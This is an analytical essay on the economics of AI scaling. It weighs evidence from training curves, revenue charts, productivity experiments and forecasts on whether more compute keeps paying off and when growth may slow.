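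This curve is much steeper than OpenAI's. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took four times the compute in Khatri and colleagues' runs, while going from 20% to 80% on AIME took about 10,000 times the compute for OpenAI's model. The two studies used different models, tests and training problems, and a percentage of the possible gain isn't a percentage of correct answers. Still, reinforcement learning seems unlikely to have one characteristic slope. Khatri and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, which may have made their runs level off sooner than runs with a steady supply of new problems.

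The ceilings can also change. In an early version of the recipe, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. The larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A ceiling of 61% therefore applies only to one model trained in one way, and a developer who reaches it can change the recipe.

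Fitting an S-curve also assumes a ceiling exists. Cheng and colleagues tested that assumption by fitting both an S-curve and a plain logarithm to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. The team then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithm, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off in line with the S-curve. Short runs can't settle the matter because, in the team's simplified theoretical model of training, either curve stays within 1% of the true path as long as the chance of choosing a valid strategy rises by no more than about 30 percentage points.

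### What a larger answering budget buys

A model may use more compute for answering because it uses more on the same task or because it takes on larger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the first should count as scaling up answering compute. If a program that takes a person twice as long to write also takes the model twice as many tokens, the model's cost remains the same fraction of the person's pay. He expects time horizons to grow roughly in proportion to answering compute at first and then to flatten. For tasks whose results are easy to check, he suggests there may be a long range over which eight times the compute doubles the horizon, which is a power law with an exponent of a third.

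METR's data on cost and time horizon look even steeper at small budgets. In a reply to Greenblatt, Ord estimated by eye that some models' horizons grow with the fifth power of the budget or faster before the curve flattens. Greenblatt answered that the curves come from cutting a model off partway through its work. A model that leaves an essential step until the end would look useless at low budgets even if it could have finished a simpler version in time, so METR's method may explain part of the steepness. Either way, returns in task length are better than logarithmic at small budgets. They become worse than logarithmic if the horizon levels off completely, which Greenblatt thinks depends on the kind of task.

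Newer models can also reach the same score for less money. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold over those eight months.

### Paying once and paying every time

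A company pays once to train a model but pays again for every answer it generates, so tripling the length of answers roughly triples the cost of serving each customer.

Ord gives an example of how little reinforcement learning added to the cost of training at first. If training o1 cost 1.01 times as much as its pre-training alone, and o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning, the total rose to only 1.1 times the pre-training cost. By his rule of thumb, getting the same improvement from longer answers would have taken three times as many tokens per answer. For a company that spends as much on answering over a model's lifetime as on pre-training it, the extra reinforcement learning would add 9% of the pre-training cost, while the longer answers would add 200%.

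Increasing reinforcement learning takes little extra compute only while it is small compared with pre-training. xAI, the company behind Grok 4, showed a chart in July 2025 suggesting that its reinforcement learning had reached the size of its pre-training. Another tenfold increase would then add nine times the pre-training compute and multiply total training compute by 5.5. That would take less compute than tripling the compute used for every answer only if the company used more than 4.5 times the pre-training compute on answering. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord estimated that companies in general had about a tenfold increase left before their reinforcement learning matched their pre-training, and enough compute for roughly another tenfold after that. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards.

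The cost of answering also falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, thanks to cheaper chips, smaller models and more concise reasoning. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect small models doing better on benchmarks than in real use, and that models below some size may be unable to do general work.

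## What better performance is worth

Doubling compute is worthwhile if the value of the extra performance exceeds the cost of the extra compute. The curves for loss, test scores and task length aren't enough to determine this, because people pay for useful work, and its value can rise faster or slower than any of these measures improves.

### When another doubling pays

Suppose ability grows logarithmically with compute, rising by one unit with every tenfold increase. Value then follows a power law in compute only if it grows exponentially with ability. To grow as fast as compute, value has to increase tenfold with each unit of ability.

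| Effect of one more unit of ability on value | Exponent on compute | Value after 1,000 times the compute | Value per unit of compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the starting value again | None (logarithm) | 4 times | 0.4% |
| Doubles it | 0.30 | 8 times | 0.8% |
| Multiplies it by 3.16 | 0.5 | 32 times | 3.2% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 1 | 1,000 times | 100% |
| Multiplies it by 100 | 2 | 1 million times | 1,000 times |

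Returns below linear can still justify a lot of spending. If a company's revenue is vC^p and each unit of compute costs c, its profit is vC^p − cC. For p below 1, profit peaks where

pvC^p = cC,

so the company should spend a share p of its revenue on compute. With an exponent of 0.5, that is half of revenue. With an exponent of 1, there is no best size. Either every unit of compute earns more than it costs or none does.

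If revenue is instead k ln C plus a constant, the most profitable compute budget is k dollars, whatever the price of compute. When that price halves, the company buys twice as much compute with the same money. Training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year don't fit this pattern unless k is growing too, for example because more people use AI.

### Altman's claim about value

Altman's third observation in *Three Observations* is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

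If value grows faster than every exponential function of intelligence, each extra unit of intelligence must multiply value by a factor that keeps rising in the long run, and the exponent on compute rises with it. For example, if intelligence is S = a ln C, where C is compute, and value is e^(mS²), the exponent at any point is 2ma² ln C. This eventually passes 1, after which returns to compute are super-linear.

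This can take a long time. In the invented example below, intelligence again rises by one unit per tenfold increase in compute, and each unit multiplies value by a factor twice as large as the one before.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Value multiplied in this step by | Exponent for this step | Total value | Value per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.20 |
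| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.90 | 64 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.51 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.81 | 2.1 million | 2.1 |

Value per unit of compute falls for the first three steps and doesn't return to its starting level until the sixth. So even if Altman is right about value, an investor could lose money on a hundred-thousandfold expansion.

Altman gives no data to support his claim about value, and the claim is hard to test without a unit for intelligence, because value that grows super-exponentially on one scale can grow linearly on another. He is also describing value to society, only part of which goes to AI companies. He compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread widely through the economy instead of staying with transistor companies.

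Falling prices limit the companies' share further. Altman writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. To earn the same revenue from that level of ability, OpenAI would have had to sell about 150 times as many tokens.

### OpenAI's charts of compute and revenue

The best-known evidence for linear financial returns to compute comes from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar. She published the figures below and wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute".

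| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | More than $20 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about tenfold, which gives an exponent of 1.02.

In February 2026, Ben West asked Ord about these charts in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. West took OpenAI to be arguing that costs rise exponentially but value does too, so the spending is justified. He contrasted this with a naive reading of METR's time horizons, in which a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so doubling the horizon can't justify more than doubling the cost. West thought that was too simple, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

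Ord replied that the match was so perfect it made him a bit sceptical. He argued that an exponent of almost exactly 1 would be a fluke, because revenue depends on many things, including competition, what people will pay for more intelligence and how many potential customers remain. The exponent would also have had to stay near 1 while the industry moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning and inference. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He didn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

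Friar's own account has causation running both ways, since she writes that revenue "funds the next wave of compute". A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose revenue is R = A√C, where A stands for everything else that affects sales, and the company always spends a share s of its revenue on compute. Measuring compute in dollars, C = sR, and substituting gives

R = sA².

If A grows 1.73-fold a year, revenue and compute both triple every year. The exponent read off the chart would be 1, although the true exponent on compute is only 0.5. Any true exponent below 1, including zero, could produce the same chart.

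Serving customers also takes compute. A company that never improved its model but served ten times as many people would need about ten times the compute and might earn ten times the revenue. Friar describes the revenue figures as a measure of OpenAI's ability to serve customers, so the charts may mostly reflect serving more customers, and they don't isolate the return to training a better model.

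The unit is also a problem, because gigawatts measure electrical power and newer chips do more calculations per watt. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, computation grew about 19-fold over the two years, which lowers the exponent to 0.79.

Another commenter, NickLaing, suspected that OpenAI had picked data that looked good, and predicted that the trend would not continue.

### Revenue in late 2026

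If OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown threefold a year from $20 billion, it would have reached about $55 billion by the end of November 2026. It was actually roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Growth over the whole year was close to the trend, but revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations.

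If OpenAI's compute was still growing threefold a year, it rose by about 20% during those two months. The Journal's sources put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Forlini describes growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Two months is too short a period to estimate an exponent, but the episode supports Ord's point that a company's revenue depends on more than its compute.

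Accounting can change the apparent returns even more. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains why news outlets had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. Comparing it with $20 billion for 2025 would make 2.5-fold growth look like 3.5-fold growth, with no change in sales.

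Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. Forlini explains that a company can take its sales for a quarter, a month or even a day and scale them up to a full year.

Current revenue alone doesn't pay for the compute either. Forlini cites a projection that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company raised its planned compute bill by $256 billion between February and July. Investors are therefore paying for compute because they expect revenue later, which is another reason for compute and revenue to rise together.

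If revenue grew in proportion to compute, the size of the economy would soon limit it. Eleven doublings would take revenue from $50 billion to about $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. At threefold growth a year, that would take seven years.

### Experiments with professionals

Experiments avoid reverse causation because the researcher decides who gets which model. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI. They completed 1,800 tasks of about ten minutes each, translating from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus.

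With each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators took 12.3% less time, and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%, or 19 cents on an average of $1.18. The slower half cut their time by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

A tenfold increase in compute raised earnings per minute by 16%, whereas linear returns would have multiplied them by ten. Merali fitted a straight line against log compute, so the fit assumes logarithmic returns, with each doubling of compute adding about 6 cents a minute.

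Even so, a doubling could pay for itself, because many workers can use the same model. Suppose 10 million people earning $50,000 a year each become 4.8% more productive, which is Merali's figure for the gain per doubling. That is worth $24 billion a year. If doubling the training run costs an extra $1 billion and the model stays in use for a year, the developer breaks even by capturing about 4% of the gain, ignoring the cost of running the model. But the next doubling costs $2 billion for the same benefit, and the sixth costs $32 billion, more than the $24 billion gain.

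Merali's second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reported weaker results from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and ranged from interpreting statistical tests to making presentation slides. Access to an AI model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by only about 6%, and that estimate is imprecise: the true effect could be anything from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase. At 6% per tenfold increase, halving the time would take more than eleven tenfold increases.

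Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain in speed to compute and the rest to better methods. This split is uncertain, partly because the margin of error is wide. The estimate for compute also doesn't adjust for release date, so it may include some of the benefit of better methods in newer models.

When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their quality grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse. The value of a better model may therefore depend on whether companies let it work alone.

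Both experiments measure the value of AI to one worker on a task chosen in advance. They leave out both new customers and the tasks that weaker models couldn't do at all, so they don't give the exponent for total economic value. Merali warns that the second experiment may understate what current models can do, because it used a chat interface with limited access to tools.

### From more code to more software

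Faster work on one stage of a job doesn't speed up the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier.

| AI tools in use | Increase in commits (saved sets of code changes) |
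|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Plus agents that work on their own | 180% |

The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. Even without counting those agents, commits rose by 140%, far more than the 30% rise in releases.

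Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 1 would mean that a given percentage increase in code always raised the next stage's output by the same percentage. If the incoming work grows A-fold and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

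[θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage gain in output from the first 1% of extra incoming work. With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%.

So even if the amount of code grew in proportion to compute, returns measured in finished software would be worse than logarithmic. Each doubling would soon add only about an eighth as much as the one before. This ceiling on finished software depends on human effort staying fixed. But companies can move people from writing code to reviewing it, and the ceiling would rise or disappear if AI also took over the later stages.

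Releases may also overstate the value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Estrada's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (2026) reports that Friar herself has described a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing.

### When a small gain makes a task possible

Automating some tasks is worth nothing until the model is reliable enough. Suppose a person charges $100 for a job. An AI attempt costs $5, checking it costs $25, and if the attempt fails, the person does the job. Using the AI saves money only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. With a very reliable model, the user can skip the checking, but each undetected failure might then cost, say, $500.

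The table shows the saving per job from the cheapest way of working, assuming that each doubling of compute doubles the odds of success.

| Success rate | Cheapest way of working | Saving per job | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Person only | $0 | – |
| 33% | AI with checking | $3 | $3 |
| 50% | AI with checking | $20 | $17 |
| 67% | AI with checking | $37 | $17 |
| 80% | AI with checking | $50 | $13 |
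| 89% | AI with checking | $59 | $9 |
| 94% | AI without checking | $66 | $7 |
| 97% | AI without checking | $80 | $14 |
| 98% | AI without checking | $87 | $7 |

Just past the first threshold, one doubling of compute multiplies the saving sixfold, which looks far better than linear. The gains then shrink, as on any S-shaped curve, until the model is reliable enough to work unchecked. The doubling that raises the success rate from 94% to 97% adds only three points to the test score but saves twice as much as the doubling before it. Improvements can therefore look small on a saturated benchmark and still be worth a lot of money.

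However, thresholds don't make returns linear across the whole economy. If each doubling of compute lets AI do new tasks worth the same total amount, value grows with the logarithm of compute. For returns to be linear, each doubling has to add tasks worth as much as all the tasks AI could already do.

Cheaper AI also opens up tasks that nobody would pay a person to do. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, gives the examples of reviewing every contract and preparing a tailored analysis for every customer. She expects demand to grow as AI becomes more capable and affordable. But tasks that were never worth a person's wages tend to be worth less each, so revenue can grow in line with compute only if there are a great many of them.

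The largest possible threshold is AI that can do most human work. In the Forethought essay, Ord mentions that AI might replace more than half of all human labour, and suggests that profits from weaker systems could pay for the later training runs. Investors who expect this can rationally accept poor returns in the meantime.

How far a company should go depends on how much it would earn by reaching the threshold. Suppose it would earn $1 trillion, the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten doublings, and weaker systems earn nothing. The first training run costs $10 billion, and each later run costs twice as much as the one before. If the first four runs fail, the fifth costs $160 billion and has a one-in-six chance of success, so it is just worth trying. If that fails too, the sixth costs $320 billion for a one-in-five chance and is not worth trying. If reaching the threshold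 would earn $10 trillion instead, all ten runs are worth trying.

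## From gain per doubling to progress per year

How soon a company reaches such a threshold depends on how much each doubling of compute adds and how many doublings happen each year. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about 2.3 times a year.

### Each curve over time

If compute makes d doublings a year, it has made dt of them after t years. Putting this into the earlier formulas gives performance as a function of time. For a logarithm,

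f(t) = f₀ + kdt,

so performance rises by the same amount, kd, every year. For a power law,

f(t) = f₀ × 2^(pdt),

which is exponential growth. For a curve with a ceiling M,

f(t) = M − (M − f₀) × 2^(−qdt),

where q is a positive constant. Each year then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the yearly gains shrink.

Halving the growth rate of compute means halving d. Fivefold growth a year becomes 2.24-fold, and fourfold becomes twofold. The table uses fourfold and twofold growth because the numbers are rounder. In the table, every curve gains 5 points from its first doubling, and methods stay the same.

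| Curve | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 5 | Gain in year 10, compute still quadrupling | Gain in year 10, compute only doubling since year 5 | Slower gain as a share of the faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15 | 3,840 | 3.9 million | 81,920 | 2% |
| Power law (10% per doubling) | 10.5 | 22.5 | 58.4 | 19.0 | 33% |
| Logarithm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Log log | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 65% |
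| Ceiling at 50 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 80% |

A slowdown in compute growth has the largest effect on the curves with the best returns. On the curve with a ceiling, the effect almost disappears because the faster developer has already made most of the available gains. From year 13, the slower developer gains more each year than the faster one.

The delay is the same on every curve, though. The level a developer would have reached in year 10 takes 20 doublings, and at the slower pace the twentieth comes in year 15. If compute were all that mattered, counting doublings would be enough to work out how long a slowdown would postpone a particular result, whatever the shape of the curve.

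### The ECI frontier

The reverse, inferring the scaling curve from a trend over time, is much harder because developers improved their algorithms and data while adding compute. For example, Epoch AI finds that the record score on ECI, the ability index without a ceiling, rose by 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the record has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year.

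Logarithmic returns produce a straight line if effective compute grows at a steady rate. With fivefold growth in compute and a tenfold gain from methods, there are 5.6 effective doublings a year, each worth about 2.5 points. If each doubling instead adds 2% less than the one before, returns are worse than logarithmic, and the same straight line requires 5.9 doublings in the first year, 6.7 in the second and 7.8 in the third. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, methods have to supply a 12-fold gain in the first year, 21-fold in the second and 45-fold in the third. All three gains are inside Ho's interval of twofold to fiftyfold, so nobody can currently rule out this decline in returns.

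The points per doubling are just as uncertain.

| Assumed yearly gain from methods | Points per doubling, non-reasoning trend | Points per doubling, trend since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Threefold | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Model families provide a partial check because their members share the same methods. The original LLaMA family gained 4.3 points per doubling. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would have raised the non-reasoning record by 10 points a year even without better methods, but the record rose by only 6. Either the stronger models at the frontier gained less per doubling, or the compute behind the record models grew more slowly than fivefold. The last step in the Llama 3.1 family, at 1.4 points per doubling, fits better. At that rate, compute would account for a little over 3 of the 6 points, and methods would have to improve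 about fourfold a year to account for the rest. That rate of improvement is plausible, but a single step between two models is weak evidence for it.

The jump from 6 points a year to 14 is even harder to read as a property of the compute curve. Training compute didn't start growing more than twice as fast in 2024. DeepSeek's scores suggest what did change. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model that the company built on the same base, scored 139.7 a month later. That is a gain of 6.6 points, more than a year's progress on the old trend. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, had added less than 4% to training compute. (R1 also uses more compute to answer, which the training figure leaves out.)

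The record then rose above its new trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. A straight line through the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches about 168 by the model's release on 9 November, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months ahead of the trend. Some of the gap could be noise, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores as results come in. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by November its score was 169.

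A model can also set a record on the index and still fall short at useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff needed done. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### Whether better methods only lower the constant

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that better algorithms don't fix a poor scaling law. He assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If improving quality required exponentially more compute before that progress, he writes, it still does afterwards, and only "the constant out the front" is lower. Computer scientists wouldn't count that as great progress on an exponential problem.

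In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the part of this claim that concerns what algorithms have done. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. An innovation that saves the same factor at every scale only lowers the constant, while one that saves a larger factor at larger scales changes how performance scales.

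Most of the innovations fit Ord's description. A modern transformer and a "retro" one, stripped of four improvements made since 2017, had nearly the same exponent. The compute savings from each innovation were mostly less than twofold, and they overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the older LSTM design, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

By contrast, the compute saved by switching from LSTMs to transformers grows with scale, as Ho noted. The saving was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. The transformer's exponent was 0.093, and these ratios imply that the LSTM's was about 30% lower. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 11 doublings of compute with a transformer and about 15 with an LSTM. So Ord is wrong about the most important algorithmic change of the period, although the transformer's loss still follows a power law with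 a small exponent, which is still poor by his standards.

Another change, from OpenAI's 2020 advice on balancing model size and data to DeepMind's, also saved more compute at larger scales, though it didn't simply change the exponent. Extrapolated to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, all the innovations together saved a factor of 3,360 relative to an LSTM. Measured in doublings, 88% of that came from these two changes. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters. The LSTM's exponent might also be better if researchers had spent years tuning LSTMs at scale.

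The finding complicates any estimate of how fast methods improve, because the estimate depends on which architecture is the baseline. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each token. If that design saves a constant factor of two in compute, the series shows no algorithmic progress relative to ordinary transformers. Its efficiency still appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, although no new method has been introduced.

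Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same innovations would have given only a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the transformer. The true difference may be larger, because later studies suggest that mixture-of-experts also helps more at larger scales. It is unclear whether this is also true of reinforcement learning, because nobody has measured its savings at different scales in a comparable way.

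Algorithms have sometimes improved how performance scales with compute, but these improvements help only as compute grows. If compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too. This evidence against Ord's premise therefore gives some support to his conclusion.

### Repeated doublings of efficiency

Lowering a constant once is a small gain. Lowering it every year is another matter, and this is the basis of Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*. Lu's model keeps a developer's power budget fixed and lets efficiency, the useful computation per unit of energy, double η times a year. The compute performed per year then grows as 2^(ηt). Adding it up from the start, and counting one year's compute at the original efficiency as already spent, multiplies total compute after t years by

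1 + (2^(ηt) − 1)/(η ln 2).

If loss falls as compute to the power −κ, raising this expression to the power −κ gives the loss relative to its starting level. In the long run, this ratio falls as 2^(−κηt). The exponent κ and the doubling rate η appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same long-run effect.

In Lu's example, the exponent is 0.048 and the goal is to cut loss from 1.0 to 0.68, where the model gives the right token a probability of about one half. That takes roughly 3,000 times the compute, or about 3,000 years on a fixed budget without efficiency gains. If efficiency doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did under Moore's law, it takes 20 years. If efficiency doubles every six months, it takes about six years.

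Most of the fitted loss floors for text are well above 0.68, so this target may be impossible. Lu's 2026 paper avoids the problem by applying the same formula to the reducible loss. The table shows how many years the formula gives for halving the reducible loss.

| Efficiency doublings a year | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 million | 1,023 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 17 | 7.1 |
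| 1 | 19 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Without efficiency gains, the rate of progress depends mainly on the exponent, and at an exponent of 0.05 progress is very slow. With one doubling a year, raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.10 shortens the wait from 19 years to 9.5. Adding a second doubling a year through efficiency gains shortens it almost as much.

Ord's constant and the exponent can be compared in the same way. The transformer's better exponent saved four or five doublings of compute for each halving of the reducible loss. A single threefold efficiency gain saves only 1.6 doublings, but if it is repeated every year, it saves as much in about three years as the transformer did for one halving. Whether a constant that keeps improving matters more than the exponent depends on how long the improvement lasts.

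Lu calls this "near-exponential progress", which is true of the reducible loss, but in the long run total loss still falls by less each year.

The model also doesn't explain where the doublings come from. Lu treats Moore's law as an expectation that organised an industry, rather than a law of nature, and concedes that AI has no agreed pace of its own. The 2026 paper's two examples differ widely, at 0.75 doublings a year for image-recognition algorithms and 4.1 for the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of ability. A newer figure from Epoch AI is close to the first. Over the year to late 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The rest of the growth came from a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency, or about 0.8 doublings.

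Ord and Lu disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord also accepts that AI progress over time is impressive, even though progress per unit of resources isn't. They differ mainly over how long inputs can keep growing. Lu argues that efficiency has to keep doubling for scaling to continue, while Ord, in his February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, calls all gains from scaling compute "naturally time-limited".

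### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues converted the limit on compute into dates using a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. The model requires only a forecast of compute. For this they used press reports of OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, assumed that chip prices would keep falling at the historical rate, and held growth constant after 2030. In this forecast, compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

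AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due one year later is delayed by one year, and a milestone due five years later is delayed by five.

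They also tried a version of their curve in which each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage than the last. With that version, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The shape of the curve matters here, unlike in the earlier table, because it changes how many doublings are needed to reach one-week tasks, and so how many of them fall in the slow period.

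So far, horizons have grown faster than the original trend, in which they doubled every seven months. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, that trend reaches 12 hours in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had already reached 12 hours by METR's central estimate. One month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings more. If each doubling takes seven months, horizons reach one month in spring 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of Cotra's interval, they reach it around the start of 2029, and the original forecast changes little.

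Ord's forecast from February 2026 was less precise. He expected some slowing in 2026, though not necessarily much, and an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

The small slowdown he expected for 2026 didn't appear on ECI. The record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 eleven months later, faster than 14 points a year even if re-estimation accounts for a few of those points. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because he had said that METR's horizons might keep rising as companies spent more on answering. He had also said that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that are easy to check, so benchmarks would make the models look better than they are. Hong's results on real work are consistent with that, as is Naam's finding that horizons inside OpenAI grew more slowly than forecast. But his forecast is hard to test with benchmarks because it allows scores to keep rising, and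 his main claim is about 2027 and later.

The supply of compute gives an earlier signal. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw hints that growth in new chip capacity, then about 2.5-fold a year, was slowing further. The hints weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Until then, OpenAI's computing power had grown faster than the chip supply, roughly quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

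Growth in the size of the largest single sites may pause first. The record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). Cottier expected no meaningfully larger data centre until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend.

If training compute eventually grew only as fast as new chip capacity, it would double 1.3 times a year instead of 2.3, a cut of 43%. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a horizon that had been doubling every 129 days would then double about every 227 days. Under logarithmic returns, ECI would rise by 11.5 points a year instead of 14 if better methods still produced a tenfold gain every year, and by 8 if progress in methods slowed in proportion to compute growth.
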